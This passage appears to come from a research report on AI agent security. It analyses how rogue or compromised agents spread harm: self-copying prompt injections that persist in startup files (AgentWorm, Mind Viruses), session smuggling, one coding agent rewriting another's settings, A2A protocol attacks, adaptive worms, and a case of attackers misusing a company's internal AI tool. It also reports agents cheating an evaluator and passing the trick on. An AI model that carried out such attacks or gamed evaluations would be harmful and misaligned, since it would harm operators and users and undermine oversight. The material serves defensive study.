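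Preventing any one of the first six conditions prevents the large-scale outcome, although good recovery (preventing *U*) would come too late to save the first files deleted. Blocking the attack's reach takes more than one measure. Defenders could stop the spread between agents and either block the activating message or keep the rule out of both released products and agents' memories. Scanning new models and add-ons would therefore not be enough by itself.

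The evidence for the individual steps is uneven.

| Step | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden rule enters an agent | Laboratory attacks on models and memories; Mini Shai-Hulud's changes to real settings | Shown, but the real case used ordinary code |
| The rule survives | AgentWorm's restarts; Mini Shai-Hulud's startup commands | Shown |
| A later condition activates it | Tests by Gao and colleagues and Pulipaka and colleagues | Shown for agents in the laboratory |
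| The agent can destroy important data | The Replit deletion, which involved no hidden rule | Shown separately |
| The rule reaches many agents | Amazon Q's official release, whose destructive prompt never ran | Partly shown |
| Recovery fails across many organizations | No known case | Inferred |
| All the steps occur in one attack | No known case in public sources up to August 5, 2026 | Inferred |

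Ordinary malware has come closer to destroying files when a set condition is met. Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that the monitoring company Datadog found in 796 npm packages in late 2025, contained code to wipe a user's files if it could neither spread nor send out stolen data. No model had to interpret that condition, so the worm isn't evidence that a dormant instruction to an AI agent would work as reliably.

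Matsuoka also warns that evidence for each step would not show that the steps work together. The success rates for the steps come from different agents, models and tasks, so multiplying them wouldn't give the probability of the whole attack. An activating message that works on one company's agents may fail on another's, and companies that keep separate backups would not all lose their data.

A dormant attack on one company requires much less than a simultaneous attack on many, because it doesn't have to reach other organizations or defeat their backups. The false note in the travel company's notebook only has to survive until a relevant booking, and the flight agent has to be able to send the passport details. Laboratory tests on single agents provide evidence for both steps, so this smaller attack is considerably better supported than the simultaneous one.

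## How one rogue agent turns others

The false note in the travel company's notebook can mislead any agent that reads it, not just the flight agent. A rogue agent can also message other agents, recommend add-ons or edit other agents' settings. Agents do all of these things legitimately too, so the company can't simply forbid these actions.

### A hired agent that questions its client

Under A2A, an agent that has received a task can ask for more information before it returns a result. For example, a car-hire agent may ask the travel company's orchestrator how old the driver is. Both agents remember the conversation, so each message can build on earlier ones.

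Unit 42 at Palo Alto Networks used such a conversation to attack a financial assistant that could view a customer's portfolio and buy shares. The financial assistant had asked a research assistant, which Unit 42 had made hostile, for a summary of market news. Unit 42 calls the technique agent session smuggling.

In one demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions that got the financial assistant to disclose its instructions, its list of tools and the customer's earlier conversation. In the other, the research assistant's extra requests led the financial assistant to buy ten shares the customer had not asked for. The customer still received the news summary. The researchers could see the exchanges between the two assistants on a developer's screen, but an ordinary chat window would probably have hidden them.

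Unlike a planted web page, whose text is fixed, a hostile agent can adapt each question to the previous answer and use what it learns in a second attack. To get the shares bought, the attacker had to know which tools the financial assistant had, and the first demonstration produced that list.

The researchers did not find a flaw in A2A itself. The attack could work wherever agents hold continuing conversations, although the risk is lower if one operator controls all the agents. Palo Alto Networks had not seen criminals use the attack, and no success rates were reported for the two demonstrations.

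### Shared files and examples worth copying

A rogue agent can reach agents outside its own conversations through a shared file. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, 100 agents worked on 71 open problems and published each successful solution in a shared library. One agent found a way to cheat the system that evaluated the solutions. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the trick spread through the library and later through direct messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure, while others reported the cheating.

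The library held a working example that the other agents had a reason to copy, and no attacker was involved. OpenAI agents likewise used a public wiki to share ways of cheating on tasks, according to a Reuters report relayed in 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026).

Hostile text is more likely to spread further if an agent saves it in its startup file than in an ordinary file. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) let pairs of agents exchange messages. They then cleared each infected agent's conversation, kept its files and connected it to a new partner. Agents that had saved the hostile text in their startup file infected the new partner in 55% of trials. The rate was only 17% for agents that had saved it in an ordinary file, mostly because they never tried to pass it on. Unlike the startup file, an ordinary file had no effect unless the agent opened it and took it seriously.

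### Settings that another agent can change

Some developers use two coding assistants on the same project, perhaps to have one review the other's work. Each assistant can then usually write to the other's settings folder.

Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a 2025 security blog post, describes an attack that spreads from one coding agent to another. Hostile text led GitHub Copilot to change Claude Code's settings. The next time the developer used Claude Code, it ran the attacker's code. Claude Code could then loosen Copilot's restrictions, which the post describes as an optional step.

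Vendors had begun to stop assistants from changing their own settings without permission, but that protection did not cover the settings of other assistants. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, decided the problem was not severe enough for an immediate fix.

The attacker has to persuade only the first assistant, because the second one's software applies the altered settings automatically. The Miasma worm has exploited the same weakness on real machines, but it changed coding assistants' settings with ordinary malware rather than through another assistant.

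### AgentWorm's 2,250 trials

Self-copying prompts date back to at least 2024, when researchers built Morris II, a worm that spread among simplified email assistants in a laboratory. It could make an assistant forward the worm's text but did not gain lasting control of the assistant.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) went further by attacking unmodified copies of OpenClaw, which had more than 40,000 active installations. They ran several copies, each with its own files, on an isolated testbed and connected them only through a simulated group chat. They infected the first agent themselves, and the agents then acted without human help.

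The infected agent tries to get another agent to add hostile text to its own startup file. The text makes the second agent carry out a task for the attacker every time it starts, and pass the text on when it replies in a shared channel. The researchers tried three delivery routes: a link to a web page, a recommended skill, and a message containing the whole text. They combined each route with three tasks, or payloads: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources, and fetching further orders from the attacker's server. They ran each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials.

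In 63% of trials overall, the agent saved the text, carried out the attacker's task after a restart, and then passed the text on during a routine exchange.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
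| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most effective route for every model except Minimax. GLM-5 resisted most attacks that came through web pages and direct messages but accepted 90% of those that came through skills. As with setup guides, a request to edit a file seems less strange in a skill than in a stranger's message. But the researchers supplied the skill packages themselves, so the 82% does not account for the difficulty of getting a hostile skill past a marketplace's checks.

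Repeated attempts also raised the success rate substantially. The infected agent could try up to three times, with up to eight turns of conversation each time. Averaged over the five models, the success rate was 46% after the first attempt and 63% after the third. DeepSeek's rate rose from 54% to 78%, while GLM-5's rose only from 48% to 56%.

The attack's success seems to have depended somewhat on the payload, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it did not. The attack succeeded in 69% of trials when it collected information and 57% when it fetched further orders. For GLM-5 and direct messages, those rates were 62% and 16%.

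The 63% figure understates how often the text spread, because it counts only trials in which the attacker's task ran. Across the five models, agents passed the text on in an average of 73% of trials. Kimi often refused to run the task after a restart but still passed the text on. An operator who looks only for harmful commands would miss agents that spread the text without running any.

The researchers also adapted the attack to the Hermes agent. Its scanner blocked the original skills, but altered versions got through, and the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials. The skill route had succeeded 91% of the time on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes loads a skill's full text only when a task calls for it, so the hostile instructions had fewer chances to run.

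### Exact copies and paraphrases

Zhang and colleagues tested how far the attack could spread by running 90 chains in which each infected agent tried to infect the next, up to a limit of five hops. In a separate set of 90 trials, the attack's text stayed in the startup file through all five restarts.

| Route | Average chain length | Success at each hop |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Web page | 4.1 hops | 86% |
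| Direct message | 3.0 hops | 74% |

These rates are high partly because the study's default model was Minimax, the easiest of the five to infect. The five-hop limit cut off many of the skill chains, which might otherwise have continued.

Direct messages worked less well than skills or web pages because a model had to write the text out again at each hop and could reword it. A skill or web page is a stored file, so every agent receives the same words. Zhang and colleagues found that, in messages, an order from a coordinator gradually turned into a suggestion from a peer, and the request to change the startup file became vaguer. They had the infected agent check each new copy word by word, but this didn't fully prevent these changes.

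Papadopoulos and colleagues observed a similar effect in chains of up to ten hops. Their messages carried an ideology, such as support for AI dominance or for whale conservation. Sometimes the ideology faded but the request to pass the message on survived, so the message kept spreading without its intended effect. The most stable messages included a request that each agent copy them exactly.

An attacker can automate the search for such wording. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model write and revise the messages over many rounds, keeping the ones that spread best. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its internal system for finding weaknesses, had found self-copying injections in simulated agent environments. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents copied the text into their own emails and files, and that OpenAI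 saw no effects outside the simulations.

### Which defences stopped AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues tested written safety instructions, limits on commands and a sandbox on four of the five models. Without defences, 65% of attacks on these models succeeded. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%. Adding a rule to treat outside content as data, not instructions, reduced it to 53%, a further drop too small to be meaningful with 180 trials. The strictest instructions also told the agent never to change its own files at the request of a message, web page or skill. With these, 37% of attacks still succeeded, including half of those that used skills.

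The written rules and the hostile text ended up in the same trusted file. When they conflicted, the model often followed the hostile text because it gave more specific steps.

Papadopoulos and colleagues got much better results with a written warning, a single paragraph that described self-spreading ideas and asked the agent not to comply with any request to do something and pass it on. In their tests, the warning stopped the spread completely. They then had a model develop more than 150 new messages to defeat it, and none got past the first agent it infected. Some agents with the warning even persuaded infected partners to remove the hostile text.

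The two studies used different models, attacks and wording, so they don't show which difference mattered. The warning addressed self-copying directly, which may have made it easier to apply than a rule about files. But Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the newly developed messages only on Claude Haiku 4.5 and did not use hostile skills. An operator would need to test the warning with the models and add-ons in its own system.

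Limits on which commands OpenClaw could run stopped every payload but hardly affected the spread. Agents still saved the hostile text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without the limits. OpenClaw changes files through a separate tool, which the limits did not cover. A sandbox stopped all the attacks because changes to the startup file stayed in a temporary copy that OpenClaw discarded after the session.

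Few operators seem to use these protections. In April 2026, the researchers collected 104 OpenClaw configuration files from GitHub and could read 82 of them. Among those 82, three files limited commands, none turned on the sandbox, and 62% required a login to reach the agent. A login doesn't help when the hostile message comes from another participant in a channel the agent has already joined.

The files included templates and backups, and only 14 belonged to active deployments. People who publish their settings may also be less careful than those who keep them private. The survey is good evidence that many operators leave the sandbox off, but not that nearly all of them do.

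### Worms that exploit software flaws

Patching software would not stop AgentWorm, because the agents it spreads through all use their tools as designed. Another kind of AI worm breaks into computers through ordinary security flaws, so the victim doesn't need to be running an agent.

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues released such a worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the vulnerabilities they exploit stops them. This one used a language model to examine each machine, plan an attack and try another if the first failed. The model was freely available and small enough to run on one graphics processor, so the worm could run it on the machines it captured, and no AI company could cut it off by closing an account.

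Over 15 runs of seven days each, the worm gained administrator access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or about 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies had seven generations. Only 44% of break-in attempts succeeded. Most of the others failed because the model made mistakes in the attack code, but each new copy could try again on machines that earlier copies had failed to break into.

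The worm also exploited flaws that became public after its model was trained, using published descriptions of them that the researchers let it access. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with such flaws. Operators may therefore have less time to patch a flaw after it becomes public.

The network was easier to attack than a typical company's. Every machine had at least one known weakness, and none had antivirus or other active defences. In the main runs, the researchers also gave the worm's copies a shared pool of processors. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in about 69% of 32 attempts. The study shows that this kind of worm can work, but not how far it would spread on a well-maintained network.

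In October, Landymore (2026) reported in *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices* on Anthropic's forecast that worms able to take over home networks might be only months away.

| | AgentWorm | Adaptive worm |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs on the victim's side | An agent that accepts text or skills from others | A computer with an exploitable flaw |
| What spreads | Instructions in a startup file | A program with its own agent |
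| How it gets in | Persuasion | A break-in |
| What patching does | Little | Closes some of its routes |

An attacker could combine the two. If an adaptive worm took over the server that runs the travel company's orchestrator, it could rewrite the orchestrator's instructions without persuading any agent.

### Contacts, success rates and the size of an outbreak

Whether an infection grows depends on how many other agents each infected agent turns. Epidemiologists call this number *R*. A simple version for agents is:

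*R* = *c* × *p*

Here *c* is the number of new agents that an infected agent contacts before someone cleans it, and *p* is the chance that a contact leads to infection. If *R* is above 1, each generation of infections tends to be larger than the last. If *R* is below 1, the outbreak eventually dies out.

With three contacts and AgentWorm's 63% success rate, *R* is about 1.9. Ten infected agents would turn about 19 others, and those would turn about 36. If only 30% of contacts succeeded, *R* would be 0.9. The average size of an outbreak, including the first agent, would then be:

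1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*) = 1 / 0.1 = 10 agents

Individual outbreaks would vary widely around that average. The first agent would fail to turn any of its three contacts about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 34%), and a few outbreaks would grow much larger than ten agents. Outbreaks can also die out by chance when *R* is above 1. With three independent contacts and a 63% success rate, about 7% would do so, although Zhang and colleagues write that any *R* above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak.

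Operators can lower *R* by reducing either *c* or *p*. Faster clean-up reduces *c* because an infected agent has less time to contact others, and a more resistant model reduces *p*. With three contacts, *R* is below 1 only if *p* is below one third. AgentWorm's 37% success rate under the strictest written instructions is still slightly too high.

Zhang and colleagues used a related model to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that each agent contacted five others in every round, which gave initial growth rates from 2.0 for Kimi to 4.2 for Minimax. The infection settled at 95–97% of the population if operators cleaned 5% of infected agents per round, and at 37–58% if they cleaned half. The five contacts were not measured, so the projection shows what would follow from the laboratory rates if real agents were that well connected.

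### Why a laboratory rate is not a real-world *p*

The 63% averages attacks that the researchers made on agents with default settings. Outside the laboratory, a hostile message arrives among other messages, and a person in the group chat might notice a request to edit a startup file. The infected agent also may not get three attempts with each contact. If it gets only one, AgentWorm's success rate is 46%, and three contacts would give an *R* of about 1.4 instead of 1.9.

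Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents with work to do spread hostile text less often, mainly because infected agents kept working on their tasks and didn't pass it on. Agents were also more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network.

Models differ so much that a single value of *p* can be misleading. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of the messages, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A population that mixes resistant and susceptible models may therefore contain groups of agents in which an infection spreads easily, even if the average *p* is low. AgentWorm's trials included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

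The only large search for self-spreading text among real agents found little. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined about 700,000 posts made up to March 18, 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found around 2,000 posts from about 400 accounts that seemed designed to spread. A few accounts had written most of the posts in each case, and activity usually stopped soon after those accounts stopped posting. Some agents repeated a message, but there was no sign that other agents then picked it up from them. The researchers also failed to develop a message that spread by itself on a local copy of the site.

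Moltbook is weak evidence about private channels and about a company's internal agents, which have more reason to trust one another. The real *p* could also be higher than a rate measured in the laboratory if an attacker tailored the text to one company's agents. Still, the search suggests that *R* was well below 1 for the messages people had tried on Moltbook by then.

### How the pattern of connections changes the result

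The formula *R* = *c* × *p* treats all agents as equally well connected. In a real system, the orchestrator may be connected to every other agent, while the others are connected only to the orchestrator.

Suppose a larger travel company has one orchestrator and 20 other agents, and one of the 20 turns rogue. If *p* is 0.63, the attack fails to turn the orchestrator 37% of the time and stops there. Otherwise, the orchestrator can reach the remaining 19 agents and turns about 12 of them. The average outbreak would infect about nine agents, but almost no outbreak would be that size, because each would usually stop at one agent or reach about 14.

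The average number of connections in this system is only 1.9 per agent, so the formula would give an *R* of 1.2, which suggests slow growth. It also would not show that the orchestrator is the most useful place to intervene. If the company made the orchestrator much harder to turn, with a *p* of 0.1, the average outbreak would fall from nine agents to about two, even if the other 20 agents were as vulnerable as before.

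Spread is much more limited in a long line of agents, where each passes work only to the next. Each infected agent has one new contact, so *R* equals *p* and can't exceed 1. If *p* is 0.63, the average outbreak would reach 2.7 agents.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested how the connections between agents affect the spread of hostile ideas in teams of six coding agents. When the first infected agent could message everyone, the ideas often spread through the team. When it could message only one colleague, who then had to persuade the others, the ideas usually failed to spread beyond that colleague. The researchers had developed the hostile messages for the fully connected team, so an attacker who tailored them to the more limited connections might do better.

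A shared notebook can undo the protection of a sparse network, because it connects agents that never exchange messages.

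## Damage to data, shared work and the whole system

A rogue agent can harm the whole travel company without corrupting any other agent. Honest agents fetch data for it, build on its results and wait for its replies. The rogue agent can therefore expose data it couldn't reach itself, put false figures into many records, or hold up every booking.

### How a local act spreads

Suppose the hotel agent turns rogue. It has no access to the customer database, but the orchestrator does. The hotel agent tells the orchestrator that a hotel requires the guest's passport number, and the orchestrator looks it up and sends it. The data at risk therefore includes anything the other agents would hand over on request, as well as what the hotel agent can open with its own login. In session smuggling, a hostile research assistant likewise exploited a financial assistant's access by questioning it.

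False results spread when other agents reuse them. If the hotel agent records a 90-euro room as costing 60 euros, the orchestrator may choose it as the cheapest. The payment agent then pays a deposit, and the customer receives a total that is too low. An agent that prepares the monthly accounts might also copy the figure. Correcting the hotel agent's record doesn't cancel the booking or fix the accounts. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) concludes that shared memory and connections between agents make a compromise much harder to undo than in a single-agent system.

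An agent can also block others by leaving work unfinished. Suppose the flight agent can hold 50 open bookings and drops one if nobody answers its questions for 30 minutes. A rogue agent could keep all 50 places full by starting fewer than two bookings a minute and never supplying the travel dates. No customer could then book a flight. The hotel and payment agents would still work but have little to do, because most trips start with a flight.

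### A2ASecBench: six attacks on the official A2A samples

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested all three kinds of harm on a system built from the A2A Project's sample code. A host agent, the orchestrator, passed users' requests to three remote agents. All four ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers changed the agents' instructions, tools and cards to make separate versions for travel, health care and finance.

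A language model adapted each attack to each setting. For each setting, the benchmark has 100 test cases for each of five attacks and 100 harmless tasks, for a total of 1,800 cases and tasks across all settings. The researchers measured the sixth attack, capability cloaking, by instead running the harmless tasks with a hostile agent in the system.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Main harm | What counted as success | Success rate | With a guardrail |
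|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent card spoofing | Lists near-copies of a genuine agent's card | Corruption | The model failed to pick the genuine card | Travel 82.0%, health care 81.6%, finance 82.8% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Runs an agent that does things its card leaves out | Corruption | The system did not notice the hostile agent | 100% in all three | Not tested |
| Agent-side request forgery | Gets a remote agent to fetch private material | Disclosure | A marker planted in that material came back | 100% in all three | 23–48% |
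| Artifact-triggered script injection | Hides a script in a document that an agent returns | Corruption | The document reached the client with its marker | 100% in all three | 91–94% |
| Half-open task flooding | Starts many tasks and withholds the details they need | Loss of service | The system timed out or kept rerouting work | 100% in all three | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | Requests tasks that depend on each other's results | Loss of service | The agents never reached a final result | 100% in all three | 66–73% |

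The 100% rates show that the sample system had no effective protection against these attacks. A company's finished system might perform differently, because developers write sample code to demonstrate a protocol and may leave out the time limits and filters that a working service needs.

Request forgery, flooding and cycles can happen without a hostile agent. In the tests, a user sent the requests and honest agents did the damage. In request forgery, another case of the confused deputy problem, the host forwards the user's request to a remote agent, which uses its own access to fetch private material, and the host returns the material to the user. A rogue agent could send its peers the same requests.

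In script injection, a remote agent sends a document containing a malicious script through the host to the user. The researchers counted an attack as successful once the document arrived. Whether the script ran would depend on how the user's browser displayed the document, so the 100% success rate measures delivery rather than harm to users.

### What the spoofing and cloaking results measure

The 82% spoofing rate, an average over several models, is slightly lower than random choice would produce. Of the models tested, Grok 4 resisted best. The researchers placed one genuine card among ten altered copies, so a random choice would pick a fake about 91% of the time. In a separate test with fewer fakes, the attack succeeded 76% of the time with three fakes and 95% with seven, compared with 75% and 88% for random choice.

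These results are good evidence that the models could hardly tell a genuine card from a close copy. In some cases the text alone was not enough to distinguish them. One kind of fake differed from the original only in its slightly higher version number, a change an honest provider might also make after an update. In such cases a model would need outside information, such as a signature from a known key, to identify the genuine card.

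To test capability cloaking, the researchers replaced one agent with a hostile one that invented its results and inflated its figures. The system's average score on harmless tasks fell by 20% in travel (from 0.853 to 0.682), 32% in health care (from 0.872 to 0.595) and 22% in finance (from 0.962 to 0.749).

If the three remote agents had equal shares of the work and the hostile one failed at all of its share, the score would fall by a third. The measured falls were all smaller than that, so they aren't evidence that the false results also spoiled the other agents' work. The hostile agent was instructed to label its output as fabricated, and the system still didn't notice, which suggests the host checked very little. But an attacker would hide the deception better, and the test doesn't show how much harm well-disguised errors would do.

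### A filter in front of the system

Li and colleagues repeated four of the attacks with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filter, placed between the user and the system. It stopped more than half of the forged requests, which contained recognizable signs such as addresses inside a private network. It did little against flooding, because an honest customer might also send an incomplete hotel search. The harm comes from the number of such searches, which a filter that judges one message at a time can't detect.

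Li and colleagues also tried the attacks on two other kinds of multi-agent system. Three of the six attacks applied to a system they built with LangGraph, a software framework, and all three succeeded every time. On the Agent Network Protocol, a rival to A2A, spoofing succeeded 98% of the time and the other five attacks succeeded every time. The weaknesses therefore aren't unique to A2A, though the researchers set up these systems themselves and did not test any company's live service.

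### Faulty agents in chains, hierarchies and groups

A2ASecBench used a single arrangement of agents, with the host in the middle. Existing software varies more. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) gives AutoGen as an example of a tree, CAMEL as a star, and MetaGPT as a chain, in which each agent works on the previous agent's output.

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study in which Huang and colleagues put clumsy or malicious agents into working teams with three different structures. The hierarchy lost 5.5% of its performance, while the other two structures lost 10.5% and 23.7%. The researchers also let agents challenge one another's output and added an agent to review messages. In the best case, these measures corrected 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors.

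A hierarchy can do well because its lead agent sees several agents' work and can reject a result that doesn't fit. This helps only while the lead agent is reliable. If the travel company's orchestrator turns rogue, nothing above it checks the flight agent's results against the hotel agent's.

More connections between agents can help or harm a team, depending on why an agent fails. *ResMAS* (2026) studied agents that failed at random and found that teams withstood failures better as they gained agents and communication links. The arrangement of those links and the agents' instructions also significantly affected resilience. But *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) warns that fully connected teams agree quickly but are vulnerable to hostile agents, and that an attacker may be able to sway part of a chain or ring.

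These findings are compatible. Extra links help agents catch a neighbour's accidental mistake, because they have more honest answers to compare it with, but they also give a hostile agent more agents to persuade. A company that tests its system only by switching agents off at random could conclude that it should connect every agent to every other, which would make an attack like AgentWorm easier.

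Adding agents doesn't always help the attacker, though. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* reports that two attacks from earlier research succeeded 37–77% of the time against single agents that operated a computer, but never against Magentic-One, a multi-agent system. The comparison changed the software along with the number of agents, so it can't show that using multiple agents stopped the attacks. An attacker who knew how Magentic-One's agents were connected might also have chosen a different approach.

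### Five voters and one rogue

Instead of relying on a lead agent, the travel company could have five agents answer the same question and accept the majority answer. Suppose the question is whether a hotel's cancellation terms are acceptable, each honest agent is right 80% of the time, and a rogue agent always votes for the wrong answer.

The right answer needs at least three votes, and all of them have to come from honest agents. With *h* honest agents, the probability of getting them is:

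P(majority is right) = Σ C(*h*, *k*) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2ʰ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 3 to *h*

Here C(*h*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *h* honest agents are right.

| Rogue agents | Right votes needed | Calculation | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 | 94.2% |
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 0.4096 + 0.4096 | 81.9% |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.8³ | 51.2% |
| 3 | 3 of 2 | Impossible | 0% |

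A single honest agent would be right 80% of the time, so with one rogue among the five agents, the company pays for five and gets almost no improvement over one honest agent. With two rogues, it would do much better to ask one honest agent, if it knew which ones were honest.

If the company finds the rogue, ignores its vote and settles ties among the other four agents at random, accuracy rises from 81.9% to 89.6%. That is still below the 94.2% reached with five sound agents, because four voters correct each other's mistakes less well than five.

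### Why copies of one model make poor voters

The calculation assumes the agents make mistakes independently. Five agents built on the same model probably don't, because they learned from the same data, tend to misread the same wording and may be reading the same hotel listing.

For example, suppose that one listing in ten is misleading enough to fool all five agents. On the others, each agent is right 88.9% of the time, so its overall accuracy is still 80%. With no rogue present, the majority is right 89.0% of the time instead of 94.2%. If the agents always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent.

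Shared weaknesses matter even more when an attacker is involved. Hostile text that makes one copy of a model go rogue is likely to do the same to other copies that read it. A single web page could then raise the number of rogue agents from zero to five at once, skipping the table's intermediate steps.

The company can reduce this risk by using different models and having them check different sources. Both changes are necessary because different models that all read the same false price will probably agree on it, and copies of one model may misread different sources in the same way.

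### The classical limit for Byzantine faults

The vote above relies on a trusted program that counts each agent's vote once. Without one, the agents have to tell each other how they voted, and a rogue can tell the flight agent "yes" and the hotel agent "no". Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who have to agree on a plan although some may be traitors.

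The classical limit is that *n* agents can be sure of reaching agreement despite *f* Byzantine ones only if:

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

Tolerating one rogue therefore takes four agents, and tolerating two takes seven. Five agents can still tolerate only one. If a trusted counter tallies the votes, 2*f* + 1 agents are enough to outvote *f* rogues, because the rogues can't tell different agents different things.

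The extra agents are necessary because silence is ambiguous. Up to *f* rogues may never reply, so an honest agent can't wait for more than *n* − *f* messages. But the missing agents might be honest and merely slow, in which case all *f* rogues are among those that replied. That leaves *n* − 2*f* honest replies, and they have to outnumber the *f* rogue ones:

*n* − 2*f* > *f*, so *n* > 3*f*

This version of the argument applies when messages can arrive late. When every message arrives on time, the same limit holds for a different reason, as an example with three agents shows. If the orchestrator tells the hotel agent "book" and the flight agent claims that the orchestrator told it "cancel", the hotel agent can't tell which one is lying. Signatures can solve this problem because the flight agent can't forge the orchestrator's signed message. With signatures and timely delivery, agents can tolerate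 more rogues than the classical limit allows.

The limit also assumes that everyone knows who the members are and that no more than *f* of them are faulty. An open registry can break the first assumption, because one attacker can list many agents. A shared model can break the second, because text that turns one agent rogue can turn others that use the same model. A hundred agents can tolerate 33 rogues, but the same text could turn 34. Even when all the assumptions hold, the honest agents are guaranteed only to agree with each other, and they can still agree on a false price if they all started with it.

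### Language-model agents that exceeded the limit

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that teams of language-model agents often tolerated more malicious members than the classical limit allows. In teams of seven, conventional agents failed completely once more than two or three members were malicious. Language-model agents still solved school mathematics problems correctly when six of the seven were malicious, under most patterns of connection between agents.

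This result is compatible with the classical limit, which covers every possible behaviour by the rogues and assumes that honest agents have no other way to check what they hear. An agent that can work through a mathematics problem doesn't need to trust the majority. And when only one honest agent is left, it has no other honest agent to disagree with. The result is therefore evidence that models can recognize correct answers. That ability helps much less with a hotel's price or a new bank account, which an agent can't work out for itself.

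The same paper proposes a voting method called CP-WBFT that gives more weight to confident answers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticizes the method for relying on each agent to report its own confidence, since a rogue has an incentive to claim certainty. The later paper instead has the receiving agent judge how much confidence an answer deserves, and it arranges the connections between agents to limit a rogue's influence. A rogue can then no longer set its own weight directly, although it can still try to write a convincing answer.

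### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance's investigation found that they had misused an internal AI tool during the theft, making this the most costly known case of attackers using a company's own AI against it.

The intrusion began in June, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). An engineer on the wallet team, which runs the systems that hold customers' assets, downloaded a tampered developer tool. He had been looking for an AI coding product, according to *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026). Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and whom he worked with.

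In September, someone posing as a project director at a fake company approached another engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test to his work computer. The test contained malware, and Binance's security software did not detect it.

On October 20, the attackers used this engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to reach the devices of two wallet engineers. On one of them they found a token that let its holder deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes, they had drained 233.46 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets. They then moved on to other currencies, including Bitcoin.

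Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that a wallet's private key had leaked. The attackers apparently didn't need the keys, because the signing service would use them on request. The hotel agent in the earlier example got the passport number the same way, though the service that acted for the attackers at Binance was conventional software.

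The theft also harmed customers whose assets were not stolen, because they temporarily lost access to their accounts when Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals while it checked its systems. By November 3, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted, and Binance promised to cover customers' losses.

### What the AI tool did and didn't do

The tool helped the attackers get from one employee's computer to two more valuable ones. It played no known part in the tampered download, the fake interviews or the script that moved the money. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that the company's report does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft.

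These accounts omit what the tool was for, what it could access and how the attackers got it to help them. Constantin describes one tool and EconoTimes several. If the attackers planted text that redirected an agent, this was a turned agent in the full sense. If they opened a chat window under the engineer's login and asked for information, the tool worked as designed, but for an unauthorised user. Protection against prompt injection would help in the first case, while stricter limits on what each employee's login can access would help in both.

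It is also not known whether the attackers needed the tool for the theft or whether it only saved them time. They already controlled a work computer inside the company, and thieves reached well-protected systems from such computers long before AI tools existed.

Binance has since rebuilt the tool, which suggests the company considered it unsafe to keep. In late November, its co-chief executive said the company had loosened some permissions during that year's push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). It isn't clear from the statement whether the attackers used those permissions. Binance now plans to limit employees to the information their jobs require and to have three outside firms audit its security.

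The attackers' identity is also disputed. The FBI and the US Secret Service blame a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denies it.

### Evidence from outside laboratories

Binance lost more money than the victims of any other incident described so far, but its case offers little evidence about damage between agents. Nobody has reported that the AI tool misled other agents, and the final step needed only a script and stolen credentials.

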